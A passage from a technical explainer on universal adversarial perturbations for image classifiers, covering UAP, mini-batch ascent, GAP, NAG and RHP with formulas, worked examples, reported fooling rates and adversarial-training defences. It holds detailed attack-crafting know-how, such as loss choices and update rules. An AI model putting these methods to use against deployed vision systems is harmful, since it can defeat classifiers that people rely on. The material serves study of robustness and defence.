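Each new step can push the pattern over its budget. The projection P replaces v with the nearest permitted pattern, where "nearest" again means smallest L2 distance. For the two usual norms this comes to:

L2: P(v) = v · min(1, ξ / ‖v‖₂)

L-infinity: P(v)_i = v_i, cut to the range from −ξ to ξ

An L2 limit shrinks the whole pattern by one factor and keeps its direction, while an L-infinity limit changes only the values beyond it, which changes the direction. For v = (0.6, 0.5), an L2 limit of 0.55 gives about (0.42, 0.35), and an L-infinity limit of 0.55 gives (0.55, 0.5).

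The projection does not depend on the images, so it can undo the step the algorithm has just taken, as well as steps taken for earlier images.

### Three images in two dimensions

The effects of adding and projecting are easiest to see in images with only two values, where v = (v₁, v₂). Suppose image A's label changes once v₁ reaches 0.6, and image B's once v₂ reaches 0.5. Both boundaries are straight, so one DeepFool step reaches either boundary, and the small overshoot can be ignored.

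The algorithm starts at (0, 0) and processes A, which gives (0.6, 0). The model still gives B its old label, so the algorithm adds (0, 0.5) and reaches (0.6, 0.5). This perturbation fools the model on both images. Its L2 norm is √(0.36 + 0.25) ≈ 0.78, so it needs no projection with a budget of 1.

With a budget of 0.75, the projection multiplies the pattern by 0.75/0.78 and gives about (0.576, 0.480). Both values are now just short of their boundaries, so the pattern fools the model on neither image. Further passes don't help. The next step for A gives (0.586, 0.469) after projection, the next step for B gives (0.570, 0.487), and the pattern keeps moving between points like these without reaching either boundary. The pattern after the first step, (0.6, 0), was better because it is within the budget and fools the model on A, but the algorithm has no step that keeps the best pattern it has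 found.

Now set the budget back to 1 and add an image C, which changes its label once v₁ falls to −0.7:

| Image processed | Extra step | Pattern afterwards | Label changes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | A |
| B | (0, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) | A and B |
| C | (−1.3, 0) | (−0.7, 0.5) | B and C |
| A, second pass | (1.3, 0) | (0.6, 0.5) | A and B |
| B, second pass | none, skipped | (0.6, 0.5) | A and B |
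| C, second pass | (−1.3, 0) | (−0.7, 0.5) | B and C |

The pattern (−0.7, 0.5) has a norm of 0.86, so the budget does not limit it. No pattern of any size can fool both A and C, because they need opposite changes. This is why the definition requires fooling most images, not all of them. If the attacker sets the required fooling rate at 60%, the algorithm stops after the first pass, having fooled two of the three images. At 80%, it alternates between the same two patterns forever, so in practice someone has to limit the number of passes.

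The order of the images matters too. The first pass ends at (−0.7, 0.5) in the order A, B, C but at (0.6, 0.5) in the order C, B, A, because whichever of A and C comes last overrides the other. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour in real use, where UAP's updates oscillate because different samples often pull in conflicting directions, and the resulting perturbation is often worse than the best available.

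With an L2 budget of 2,000, UAP fooled CaffeNet on 85.4% of its 10,000 crafting images. It would have reached far fewer if the images' boundaries all faced in perpendicular directions, as those of A and B do. If n such boundaries each lie at distance d from their images, a pattern needs an L2 norm of d√n to reach them all. For CaffeNet, d is roughly 51 by the estimate given earlier, so a budget of 2,000 would cover about (2,000/51)² ≈ 1,500 images, or 15% of the set. A step computed for one image must therefore help with many others, as we would expect from the shared directions in the decision boundary. When that help is enough to fool an image, step 2 of the algorithm skips it.

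### White-box results

With 10,000 crafting images, the patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made for six ImageNet networks had these fooling rates on the validation images:

| Network | L-infinity budget 10 | L2 budget 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

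All of these are white-box results, and the patterns work less often on other networks. The networks' ranking also differs between the two columns. VGG-16 is the most vulnerable of the six under the L2 budget but the second least vulnerable under the L-infinity budget, so robustness can't be judged from either column alone.

The attack needs surprisingly little data. A perturbation crafted on only 500 images changed GoogLeNet's predicted labels for more than 30% of the validation images, compared with 78.9% for one crafted on 10,000 images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half of them had no image in the 500-image set. The 30% result would be hard to explain if the algorithm were merely combining changes that each worked on a single image.

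Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran the algorithm on GoogLeNet with five different shufflings of the crafting images. To compare the resulting patterns, they divided each by its length and took the inner product of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. No inner product exceeded 0.1, so every pair of patterns was at least 84 degrees apart. In the worked example, reversing the order of the three images also turns the pattern by more than 90 degrees.

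The five patterns look alike despite their low inner products. This may be partly because an inner product compares two patterns value by value. If a fine texture is shifted by a few pixels, its inner product with the original can be near zero, even though a convolutional network responds to both in much the same way because it applies the same filters at every position. The low inner products therefore show that the patterns differ as vectors, but not that they exploit different weaknesses.

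### Fine-tuning on precomputed patterns

The variety of patterns matters for defending a network. The obvious defence is to make some patterns and train the network to classify images correctly despite them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F, the network with the highest fooling rate. They made a pool of ten patterns and trained the network for five more epochs, or passes through the training data. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving a pattern from the pool. They scaled the pattern for each image to the smallest multiple that fooled the network, since this led to less overfitting than adding it at full strength.

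They then ran UAP again on the fine-tuned network, with the same L-infinity budget of 10. The new pattern still had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. The error rate on clean images rose only slightly. When they repeated the procedure, crafting ten new patterns against the fine-tuned network and training it for five more epochs, the fooling rate was 80.0%. Further rounds never brought the rate below 76.2%.

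This test was fair because the attacker crafted a new pattern after the defence was in place. Testing only the ten old patterns would probably have made the defence look much stronger. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to using patterns fixed in advance, which the network could learn to resist without becoming robust in general. In ordinary adversarial training, the perturbations change along with the network. Doing the same with universal perturbations means crafting a new pattern, or at least improving the old one, at every training step, and UAP is far too slow for that.

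### Mini-batch ascent on a shared pattern

UAP is slow mainly because of DeepFool. For every image that the current pattern doesn't fool, DeepFool runs several rounds, and each round computes a gradient for every class it considers. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard measured about 0.8 seconds per image for GoogLeNet on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, a pass through 10,000 images would take over two hours if the algorithm skipped none. The images also have to be processed one at a time, because each step starts from the pattern that the previous step produced.

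According to Zhang and colleagues, Dai and Shu kept DeepFool but chose steps that pointed in a similar direction to the previous ones, because they found that the smallest step for one image isn't the best one for building a shared pattern. This made the algorithm converge faster and raised its fooling rate by 9%.

Most later work dropped DeepFool altogether. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, treated the pattern as a single set of adjustable numbers, much like the weights of a network, and looked for the pattern that maximises the average loss:

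maximise (1/m) Σ_i L(x_i + v, y_i) subject to ‖v‖_p ≤ ξ.

The average loss changes smoothly with v, so unlike the fooling rate it has a useful gradient. The attacker draws a small batch B of images, averages their gradients and moves the one shared pattern:

g = (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} ∇ₓL(x + v, y)

v ← P(v + α · sign(g))

α is the step size, and P is the same projection as before. The update repeats FGSM many times in small steps, but it averages the gradient over many images and applies the change to a single perturbation they all share. One backward pass gives the gradient for the whole batch, with no separate calculation for each class.

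In the example with A, B and C, averaging the gradients stops the alternation seen with UAP. Suppose the loss depends in the same way on each image's distance to its boundary. A is slightly closer to its boundary than C is, so its loss has a larger gradient and the average gradient points towards A. As the pattern moves that way, A's gradient grows and C's shrinks. Under an L2 budget of 1, the signed steps settle at about (0.71, 0.71), a pattern that changes the labels of A and B. With batches of one image, however, C's gradient would still move the pattern back each time C was processed.

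Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a pattern can reach a high average loss by making the model extremely wrong about a few images. Suppose a pattern gives one image in ten a loss of 100 and the other nine a loss of 0.1 each, for an average of about 10. A second pattern gives all ten images a loss of 3, so the model assigns each true label a probability of only 5%. The second pattern would be a much better attack, but its average is 3. Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped each image's loss at a value β. With β = 9, the first pattern's average falls to 0.99 and the second's stays at 3. Once an image's loss exceeds the cap, its gradient is zero and it stops influencing the pattern, much as UAP skips images it already fools. On Inception-V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, the attack worked better with the cap.

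Shafahi and colleagues compared their method with the published UAP code on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with ten passes each and an L-infinity budget of 10. They measured accuracy on the validation images:

| | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy with the UAP pattern | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy with the mini-batch pattern | 19.8% | 22.5% |
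| Time to craft the UAP pattern | 9,856 seconds | 6,076 seconds |
| Time to craft the mini-batch pattern | 482 seconds | 953 seconds |

Mini-batch ascent was about 20 times faster than UAP on GoogLeNet and 6 times faster on VGG-16, and its perturbations raised the error rate more. On GoogLeNet, they raised it by 49.9 points, compared with 29.0 for UAP.

The UAP patterns in this comparison were probably weaker than the published ones. At the published fooling rate of 78.9%, only 21.1% of labels would stay unchanged, so GoogLeNet could reach an accuracy of 40.7% only if the pattern also corrected nearly 20% of all images, which is hard to believe. UAP had half as many images here and had to stop after ten passes. The experiment therefore shows that UAP does worse with the same amount of data and number of passes, but not how good its patterns would become with more of both.

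Later results suggest that a gap would remain. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, ran mini-batch optimisation with several loss functions, again under an L-infinity budget of 10. With cross-entropy loss, the fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images were 96.2% for VGG-16 and 94.7% for VGG-19, compared with 78.3% and 77.8% for UAP. They used 20,000 crafting images, twice as many as UAP, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The lower figures from 2017 seem to reflect the limits of UAP's search more than any robustness in the networks.

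Shafahi and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient methods, such as mini-batch ascent, have convergence guarantees if the step size shrinks over time. But in most of their experiments they used signed steps, with a fixed size of 1 in the comparison with UAP, which the guarantees don't cover. They chose signed steps because they worked better in practice. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, plain gradient steps reduced a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 42.6%, while signed steps reduced it to 13.8% and were less sensitive to the choice of step size.

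The sign operation also discards information. In an example from *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), one batch has a gradient of −0.01 for some colour value and the next has a gradient of 1.00. The two signed steps cancel exactly, although the second gradient is a hundred times larger in magnitude. Larger batches have steadier gradients and lose less information, but Liu and colleagues found that very large batches produce patterns that generalise less well. Their method, SGA, adds up the gradients of many small batches before it takes one signed step.

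The average-loss objective is still the usual starting point. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) builds on it. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies almost the same update, without the sign, to neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals, where one fixed perturbation must disrupt the decoding of many different messages.

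### Training against a pattern that keeps changing

Because each update takes little computation, Shafahi and colleagues could also build a better defence by training a network and a universal perturbation against each other. For every batch, they adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, then moved the perturbation one signed step to raise it. The perturbation carries over from batch to batch instead of being crafted from scratch, so training takes only about twice as long as usual. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, also crafted perturbations during training, but took several steps for each update of the network. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 times as much computation as normal training.

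Shafahi and colleagues tested AlexNet on ImageNet against patterns crafted after training, with an L-infinity budget of 10. An ordinary AlexNet had an accuracy of 56.4% on clean images and 3.9% on perturbed ones, while the defended version had 49.5% and 42.0%. The defense thus reduced the accuracy lost to the perturbation from 52.5 points to 7.5, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6.9 points. A faster variant uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the pattern. It adds almost nothing to the training time, but its accuracy on perturbed images was only 28.3%.

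These figures aren't directly comparable with the 76.2% from the fine-tuning experiment, which is a fooling rate on a different network. Still, a loss of 7.5 points is far better than a changed answer on three images out of four. The main difference between the two defences is that Shafahi and colleagues kept updating the perturbation as the network learned. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) extended this method by training with a separate perturbation for each class. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, a universal perturbation then lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

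## GAP: training a network to produce the perturbation

UAP and mini-batch ascent adjust the colour values of the pattern directly, whereas GAP adjusts the weights of a neural network, called a generator, and uses the network's output as the pattern. Poursaeed and colleagues built one version that produces a universal perturbation and another that produces a separate perturbation for each image.

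### From random noise to a fixed pattern

For a universal perturbation, the attacker first draws a random pattern Z the size of an image, with every value between 0 and 1. Z then stays the same throughout training. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Pass Z through the generator f_Θ, where Θ stands for the generator's weights.
2. Scale the output to fit the budget ξ: v = f_Θ(Z) · min(1, ξ / ‖f_Θ(Z)‖_p).
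3. Add v to a batch of training images and clip the results to the valid range of colour values.
4. Pass the clipped images through the classifier under attack and compute a loss from its output probabilities.
5. Backpropagate the loss through the classifier to the generator, and adjust Θ. The classifier's own weights stay frozen.

After training, the attacker runs the generator once more, keeps v and can throw the generator away.

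The scaling in step 2 differs from UAP's projection when the budget is L-infinity. If the budget is 10 and the largest value in the generator's output is 25, scaling multiplies every value by 0.4, so 25 becomes 10 and 5 becomes 2. UAP would cut the 25 to 10 and leave the 5 unchanged. Scaling keeps the shape of the pattern, but a single large value weakens all the others, so the generator has to learn to spread its output evenly. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that it did, using the maximum permitted change at each pixel. An L2 budget allows an uneven distribution, and under that budget a pattern for VGG-16 had a bird-like shape in its top left corner.

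"Generative Adversarial Perturbations" tests two generator designs, both from research on turning one kind of image into another. A U-Net compresses its input in stages and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. A ResNet generator shrinks its input, passes it through a series of blocks that each add a correction, and enlarges the result. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments, although the universal results under the L2 budget come from a U-Net.

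The method takes its name from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by training against the other. GAP keeps the generator and the random input but replaces the discriminator with a "fooling loss" computed from the frozen classifier, so only the generator is trained. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator's loss to the fooling loss, but got worse results. The budget already keeps the perturbation faint, so also requiring the image to look natural probably only restricted the attack.

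### Why the losses contain a logarithm

The fooling loss builds on the cross-entropy for a class c, H_c = −log k_c(x̂), where x̂ is the perturbed and clipped image and k_c is the probability the classifier gives to class c. The generator's training minimises one of three losses:

- untargeted, away from the true class y: −log H_y
- untargeted, towards the class ll that the classifier finds least likely for the clean image: log H_ll
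- targeted, towards a chosen class t: log H_t

The extra logarithm divides the gradient of the cross-entropy H by H itself. If the classifier gives an image's true class a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy for that class, H_y, is about 0.01. Its gradient with respect to the class's raw score, before the classifier converts scores into probabilities, has size 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Without the logarithm, the image would hardly influence the update, even though it is far from being misclassified. Dividing by H_y raises the gradient to about 1. Once the pattern has pushed the true class down to a probability of 0.0001, H_y is about 9.2, and dividing by it reduces the gradient from about 1 to 0.11. Training therefore concentrates on images the pattern doesn't yet fool. Shafahi and colleagues capped the loss for the same reason, but their cap removes an image's influence entirely, while the logarithm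 only reduces it.

In the other two losses, the logarithm has the opposite effect. An image that already has a probability of 0.99 for the chosen class gets a gradient of about 1 instead of 0.01, and an image at 0.0001 gets 0.11 instead of 1. Training therefore keeps focusing on images where the attack already succeeds, which may not be what an attacker wants. All of this assumes a separate logarithm for each image, as in the formulas. If the logarithm comes after averaging the cross-entropy over a batch, it multiplies every image's gradient by the same factor and changes only the size of the step.

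Poursaeed and colleagues found that the two untargeted losses performed about equally well. Weng and colleagues later tested both losses without the logarithm, and aiming for the least likely class was clearly worse. Fixed patterns optimised directly for ResNet-50 had a fooling rate of 84.8% when aiming for the least likely class and 91.8% when moving away from the current label. Weng and colleagues suggest that the farthest decision boundary is harder to reach than the nearest one. A fixed pattern would also have to push towards many classes at once, because the least likely class varies from image to image.

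### White-box results against UAP

Poursaeed and colleagues set the fooling rates of their universal patterns on the ImageNet validation images beside published figures for UAP:

| Budget | Network | GAP | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| L2, 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| L2, 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
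| L-infinity, 10 | Inception | 82.7% (version 3) | 78.9% (version 1) |

GAP has a higher fooling rate than UAP on both VGG networks under both budgets, by 2 to 10 points. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report 78.3% for UAP on VGG-16 under the L-infinity budget, not 78.8%, which makes GAP's lead slightly larger.) On ResNet-152, UAP is ahead by 9 points. GAP's difficulty with this network is probably not limited to the L2 budget, because ResNet-152 again had the lowest fooling rate, at 73.8%, when *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* re-ran GAP on five networks under the L-infinity budget.

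The Inception row can't be used to rank the methods because UAP's figure is for GoogLeNet, the first version of Inception, while GAP's is for Inception-v3, a later network with a different design. Poursaeed and colleagues note this difference in a footnote. They also used a different loss for Inception-v3, based on the gap between raw class scores. Both the 2025 comparison and the survey by Zhang and colleagues list GAP's 82.7% under GoogLeNet instead of Inception-v3.

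### Feeding the image to the generator

In the second version of GAP, the generator receives the image x instead of the random pattern Z and outputs f_Θ(x). Scaling, clipping and loss work as before. Poursaeed and colleagues considered having the generator output the finished adversarial image, but chose to output only the perturbation because its size was easier to control that way.

The result is a universal function rather than a universal perturbation, because two images generally get different perturbations. Papers don't always distinguish the two. Weng and colleagues count such generators among universal attacks because one trained generator can be applied to any image, and their generator experiments use this image-dependent version by default.

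With an L-infinity budget of 10, the two versions of GAP had these fooling rates:

| Network | Fixed pattern | Perturbation computed from the image |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

Adapting the perturbation to each image helped a great deal on Inception-v3, but on VGG-16 the function did slightly worse than the fixed pattern. The best possible function is never worse than the best fixed pattern, so the VGG-16 result must reflect how well the training went, and a single pair of figures is weak evidence of how much an attacker gains from adapting. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that these generators tended to produce simple patterns that work for most images, mixed with some features of the input.

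The generator's main advantage over ordinary image-dependent attacks is speed. For Inception-v3, it took an average of 0.28 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time, whereas a strong iterative attack could take minutes.

### Attacking every pixel's label

Poursaeed and colleagues used the same generators against semantic segmentation, in which a network gives a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. The true label and the wanted label become whole maps, and the loss covers all the pixels. They attacked a network called FCN-8s on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, and trained a fixed pattern to make it output one chosen label map whatever the photograph showed. The success rate is the share of pixels that received the wanted label:

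| L-infinity budget | GAP, fixed pattern | Earlier iterative method, fixed pattern | GAP, image-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.5% | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

The earlier method, by Metzen and colleagues, adapts iterative attacks to segmentation, and its success rate is within about a percentage point of GAP's at every perturbation budget. These rates probably overstate the effect of both attacks, because street photographs have similar layouts, with road at the bottom and often sky at the top, so some pixels would match the target map without any perturbation. The perturbation patterns resembled the target map.

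For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues measured the mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth agree on a class divided by the area that either covers, averaged over all classes. At a budget of 10, a fixed pattern reduced it to 4.0% and an image-dependent one to 2.1%.

### Generators that make many patterns

GAP trains its universal generator on a single input Z, so the loss doesn't require the generator to produce a working perturbation from any other Z. Within days of GAP's appearance in December 2017, two other groups also proposed using a generator. Both fed theirs new random numbers throughout training so that one generator could produce many perturbations.

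Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, gave the generator 100 random numbers at a time. Their untargeted loss is

max(log k_c − max_{i≠c} log k_i, 0) + α‖v‖_p,

where c is the label of the clean image and the probabilities are those for the perturbed one. The first term is the lead that c still has over its closest rival, and it becomes zero as soon as another class overtakes. The second term, which GAP lacks, favours smaller perturbations. Training also starts with a tenth of the permitted size and increases it whenever progress stalls.

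They claim to outperform UAP consistently, but their table supports this only for the L-infinity budget, under which their method has the higher error rate on unseen images in all six tests, three on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Under the L2 budget, UAP does better in four of the six. An appendix compares their ImageNet error rate for VGG-19, 84.6%, with GAP's fooling rate of 80.1% and a similar fooling rate for the third generator. Their VGG-19 misclassifies 29% of clean images, so if their error rate includes those mistakes, the comparison favours their method.

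A more informative experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a generator trained on a fixed random input with one trained on inputs that kept changing. The error rates differed by at most one percentage point on each of three networks, so learning to make many patterns didn't noticeably weaken them.

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, made variety part of the loss. NAG stands for network for adversary generation, and its aim is to learn the whole distribution of patterns that fool a classifier. For each batch, it draws as many random vectors as there are images, each with 10 numbers, and turns every vector into a pattern. It then adds the patterns to the images twice, the second time in shuffled order, so that each image appears with two different patterns, v and v′. With q for the classifier's output probabilities, the loss for one image is

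−log(1 − q_c(x + v)) − λ · d(q(x + v), q(x + v′)).

The first term lowers the classifier's confidence in the clean label c. The second rewards a large distance d between the outputs for the same image under the two patterns. Without the second term, the generator could return the same effective pattern whatever the random numbers were.

With a budget of 10, NAG's white-box fooling rate, averaged over 100 patterns, was 90.4% on GoogLeNet (standard deviation 1.6 points) and 87.2% on ResNet-152 (2.7 points). Almost any pattern the generator makes is therefore strong. NAG's average was higher than UAP's published rate on five of six networks and slightly lower on VGG-16, where NAG averaged 77.6%.

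Its patterns also make classifiers predict a wider range of labels. With its patterns, 257 classes made up 95% of VGG-F's predictions on perturbed images, compared with 173 for UAP. The weight λ controls this range. For ResNet-50, Mopuri and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.1 to 10 increased the number of classes from 253 to 348 but lowered the fooling rate from 89.0% to 76.3%.

They also picked two random input vectors and generated patterns at ten points on the line between them. The patterns changed smoothly, and their fooling rates on ResNet-152 stayed high throughout. This suggests that effective patterns form connected regions rather than isolated points. It fits the finding of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that random vectors from a suitable subspace fool a network far more often than ordinary random noise does.

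### Is the generator needed?

Any single universal perturbation that a generator outputs is a list of colour values that an attacker could have set directly. If the generator helps, it must be because adjusting its weights is a more effective way to search than adjusting the colour values.

The paths do differ. Suppose two colour values both come from one weight w, so that v₁ = v₂ = w, and the gradient of the loss is 1 for the first value and −0.2 for the second. With a step size η of 0.1, direct descent changes the two values by −0.1 and +0.02. The gradient for w is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so descent on the weight changes both values by −0.08, and the second moves in the direction that would raise the loss if it moved alone. If g is the gradient with respect to the pattern and J is the matrix of rates at which each colour value changes with each weight, then a small step changes the pattern by

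- direct: −ηg
- through the generator: approximately −ηJJᵀg.

Multiplying by JJᵀ mixes the gradients of different colour values. Convolutional generators reuse the same weights at every position, which should favour repeated textures and average out some of the noise in the gradients. We expect this to help most when the attacker has few images.

The 2025 comparison tests this fairly closely. It crafted patterns with GAP and with the mini-batch ascent of Shafahi and colleagues, using the same L-infinity budget of 10 and the same number of images. The white-box fooling rates were:

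| Network | GAP, 10,000 images | Direct, 10,000 images | GAP, 500 images | Direct, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 89.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.2% | 86.1% | 33.3% | 55.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.6% | 92.8% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 82.3% | 92.9% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.8% | 90.3% | 46.7% | 18.9% |

With 10,000 images, direct optimisation outperforms GAP on every network, by 6 to 17 points. GAP's rates on the two VGG networks are slightly above those that Poursaeed and colleagues published, so a poor reproduction doesn't explain the difference. With 500 images, where the generator should help most, GAP does better only on ResNet-152.

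Even that exception may be due more to the number of updates than to the generator. The paper's standard settings are 20 passes through the data in batches of 125, which gives 1,600 updates with 10,000 images but only 80 with 500. Another direct method in the same comparison, AT-UAP, first alters each image so that the classifier recognises it more easily, then updates the pattern against these harder cases. It reached 80.5% on ResNet-152 with 500 images and without a generator.

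Earlier results also support this. A direct method that Zhang and colleagues based on their feature account reached fooling rates of 94.3% on VGG-16 and 95.0% on VGG-19, more than ten points above GAP's published figures for the same budget. In their survey, they call the need to train a generator a drawback. Weng and colleagues compared direct optimisation with a generator that receives the image, using the same data and cross-entropy loss for both. The generator did only 3 to 6 points better, despite adapting to each image. With a loss that compares the class scores before and after the perturbation, the fixed pattern from direct optimisation did better on ResNet-50, at 94.8% against 89.4%.

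Generators still have an advantage when someone needs many patterns. In the 2025 comparison, making one pattern for VGG-16 by direct optimisation took 28 minutes, whereas a trained NAG generator makes another in a single pass. Mopuri and colleagues suggest using these patterns for adversarial training. However, Hayes and Danezis found that a generator's patterns soon become outdated. For 20 rounds, they alternated between training a generator against a CIFAR-10 classifier and retraining the classifier on the generator's patterns. After each retraining, the classifier recognised nearly all images with the old patterns, but a generator trained against the new version fooled it again. By the last round, the attack's success had fallen by only 25%.

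## RHP: striped perturbations aimed at defended models

UAP and GAP work well against the classifiers an attacker crafts them on, but much less well against classifiers with defences. Li and colleagues designed a universal perturbation, the regionally homogeneous perturbation (RHP), to attack defended models. The attacker crafts it on an ordinary surrogate model but constrains it to a regular pattern, by default vertical stripes.

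### Coarser perturbations from adversarially trained models

Li and colleagues got the idea for RHP from white-box perturbations. The perturbation they crafted against a normally trained ResNet-152 looked like fine-grained noise, while one crafted against an adversarially trained model was coarser, with neighbouring pixels tending to change together. They saw the same contrast in a model with built-in denoising layers, in universal perturbations and in a network that segments CT scans. They concluded that defended models are less robust to perturbations that are uniform within regions. If so, an attacker without access to a defended model could craft a perturbation on an undefended one and make it uniform within regions.

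The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, with no measure of uniformity, and other papers describe such perturbations differently. Shafahi and colleagues found that universal perturbations against their hardened AlexNet had little geometric structure compared with those against an ordinary AlexNet. Mummadi and colleagues found that universal perturbations that still fool a hardened model become clearly visible and show patterns of the scene the attacker wants the model to recognize. These descriptions can all be true, since a pattern of smooth, irregular patches is locally uniform without being geometric. But none of them is evidence for stripes in particular, which were a design choice.

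An attacker could also use an adversarially trained surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models and found that perturbations from the adversarially trained ones transferred better than those from ordinary ones. This fits the hunch behind RHP, although it doesn't show that uniformity caused the better transfer.

### The gradient transformer

RHP modifies FGSM. Before taking the sign of the gradient, the attacker passes the gradient through a small trainable module T, the gradient transformer:

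x′ = x + ε · sign(T(∇ₓL(x, y))).

With g for the gradient, the module computes

T(g) = RN(conv(g)) + g.

The first operation is a 1×1 convolution, which replaces each pixel's three colour values with three weighted sums of them and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. It uses the same weights at every pixel and doesn't use values from neighbouring pixels.

RN, for region norm, then ties the pixels of a region together. The attacker first divides the image into K regions; in the default version, every column of pixels is one region. For a value u in region k, the layer returns

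RN(u) = γ_k · (u − μ_k)/σ_k + β_k.

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the region's values across all its pixels, the three colour channels and every image in the batch. After training, the module uses running averages of both instead. Each region has its own trainable scale γ_k and shift β_k.

The last term, + g, is a residual link that adds the original gradient back. Li and colleagues initialise the region norm to return zero, so T(g) = g and the attack begins as plain FGSM before training changes the perturbation.

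The module has 12 + 2K trainable parameters. The 1×1 convolution has 9 weights, one for each pairing of an input channel with an output channel, and 3 biases. Each of the K regions adds a scale and a shift. The paper also calls the convolution 3×3 when it gives this count, but a 3×3 convolution would have 81 weights, so only the 1×1 version fits. Inception-v3 usually takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so using one region per column gives K = 299 and 610 parameters. UAP would adjust all 268,203 colour values of an image that size.

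Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the surrogate's loss for a clean image.
2. Pass g through the module to get T(g).
3. Add the resulting perturbation to the image and compute the surrogate's loss again.
4. Adjust the module's parameters to raise that loss, leaving the image and the surrogate unchanged.

Li and colleagues trained the module for 50 passes through 5,000 ImageNet validation images and tested it on another 5,000.

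### From 5,000 gradients to one pattern

As described so far, RHP is an image-dependent attack, because every image has its own gradient. But a module with 610 parameters can't learn a suitable response to each of 5,000 gradients, a problem Li and colleagues call under-fitting. An under-fitted model gives nearly the same output whatever the input. This is normally a fault, but it is useful for making a universal perturbation, so Li and colleagues deliberately combined a tiny module with a large training set.

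The shift β_k shows where the fixed part of the output comes from. It adds the same amount to every value in column k, whatever the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to β_k is the sum of the gradients for all the values it affects:

∂L/∂β_k = Σ_{j in region k} ∂L/∂y_j,

where y_j is the j-th output of the region norm. For a single image this sum has 299 × 3 = 897 terms, and training also adds it up over all the images in a batch. Adjusting β_k is therefore close to the mini-batch ascent of Shafahi and colleagues, except that one number controls a whole column. The module contains a universal perturbation from the outset, and training only has to make it larger than the part that depends on the image.

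To check whether this happens, Li and colleagues compared signal sizes at several points in the module during training. With 5,000 or 45,000 images, the output of the convolution came to depend little on the gradient, and the output of the region norm became far larger than the gradient arriving through the residual link. Because the attack keeps only the sign of the sum, the residual gradient can then change the sign of very few values. With only four training images, the convolution's output still depended on the gradient, and the attack did much worse when they replaced the gradient with a fixed input. This difference shrank with more training images.

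The module trained on 5,000 images is still only nearly independent of its input. To get an exactly fixed pattern, Li and colleagues feed it zeros instead of a gradient. The convolution then returns only its biases. If b_c is the bias for colour channel c, every pixel in column k gets the same output in that channel:

T(0) = γ_k · (b_c − μ_k)/σ_k + β_k.

The right-hand side depends on the channel and the column but not on the row, so each colour channel is constant down each column. The final pattern is ε times the sign of this output. For example, suppose a column has γ = 2, μ = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, and the biases for red, green and blue are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The outputs are −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. If ε = 16, the perturbation subtracts 16 from the red value of every pixel in the column and adds 16 to the green and blue values.

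The formula also limits the stripes to six possible colours. Three channels with two possible signs could form eight combinations, but within a column the output is a linear function of the bias, so it can cross zero at most once. If the biases increase from red to green to blue, as in the example, green can't have the opposite sign to both red and blue, which rules out two of the eight combinations.

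### How much the stripes explain by themselves

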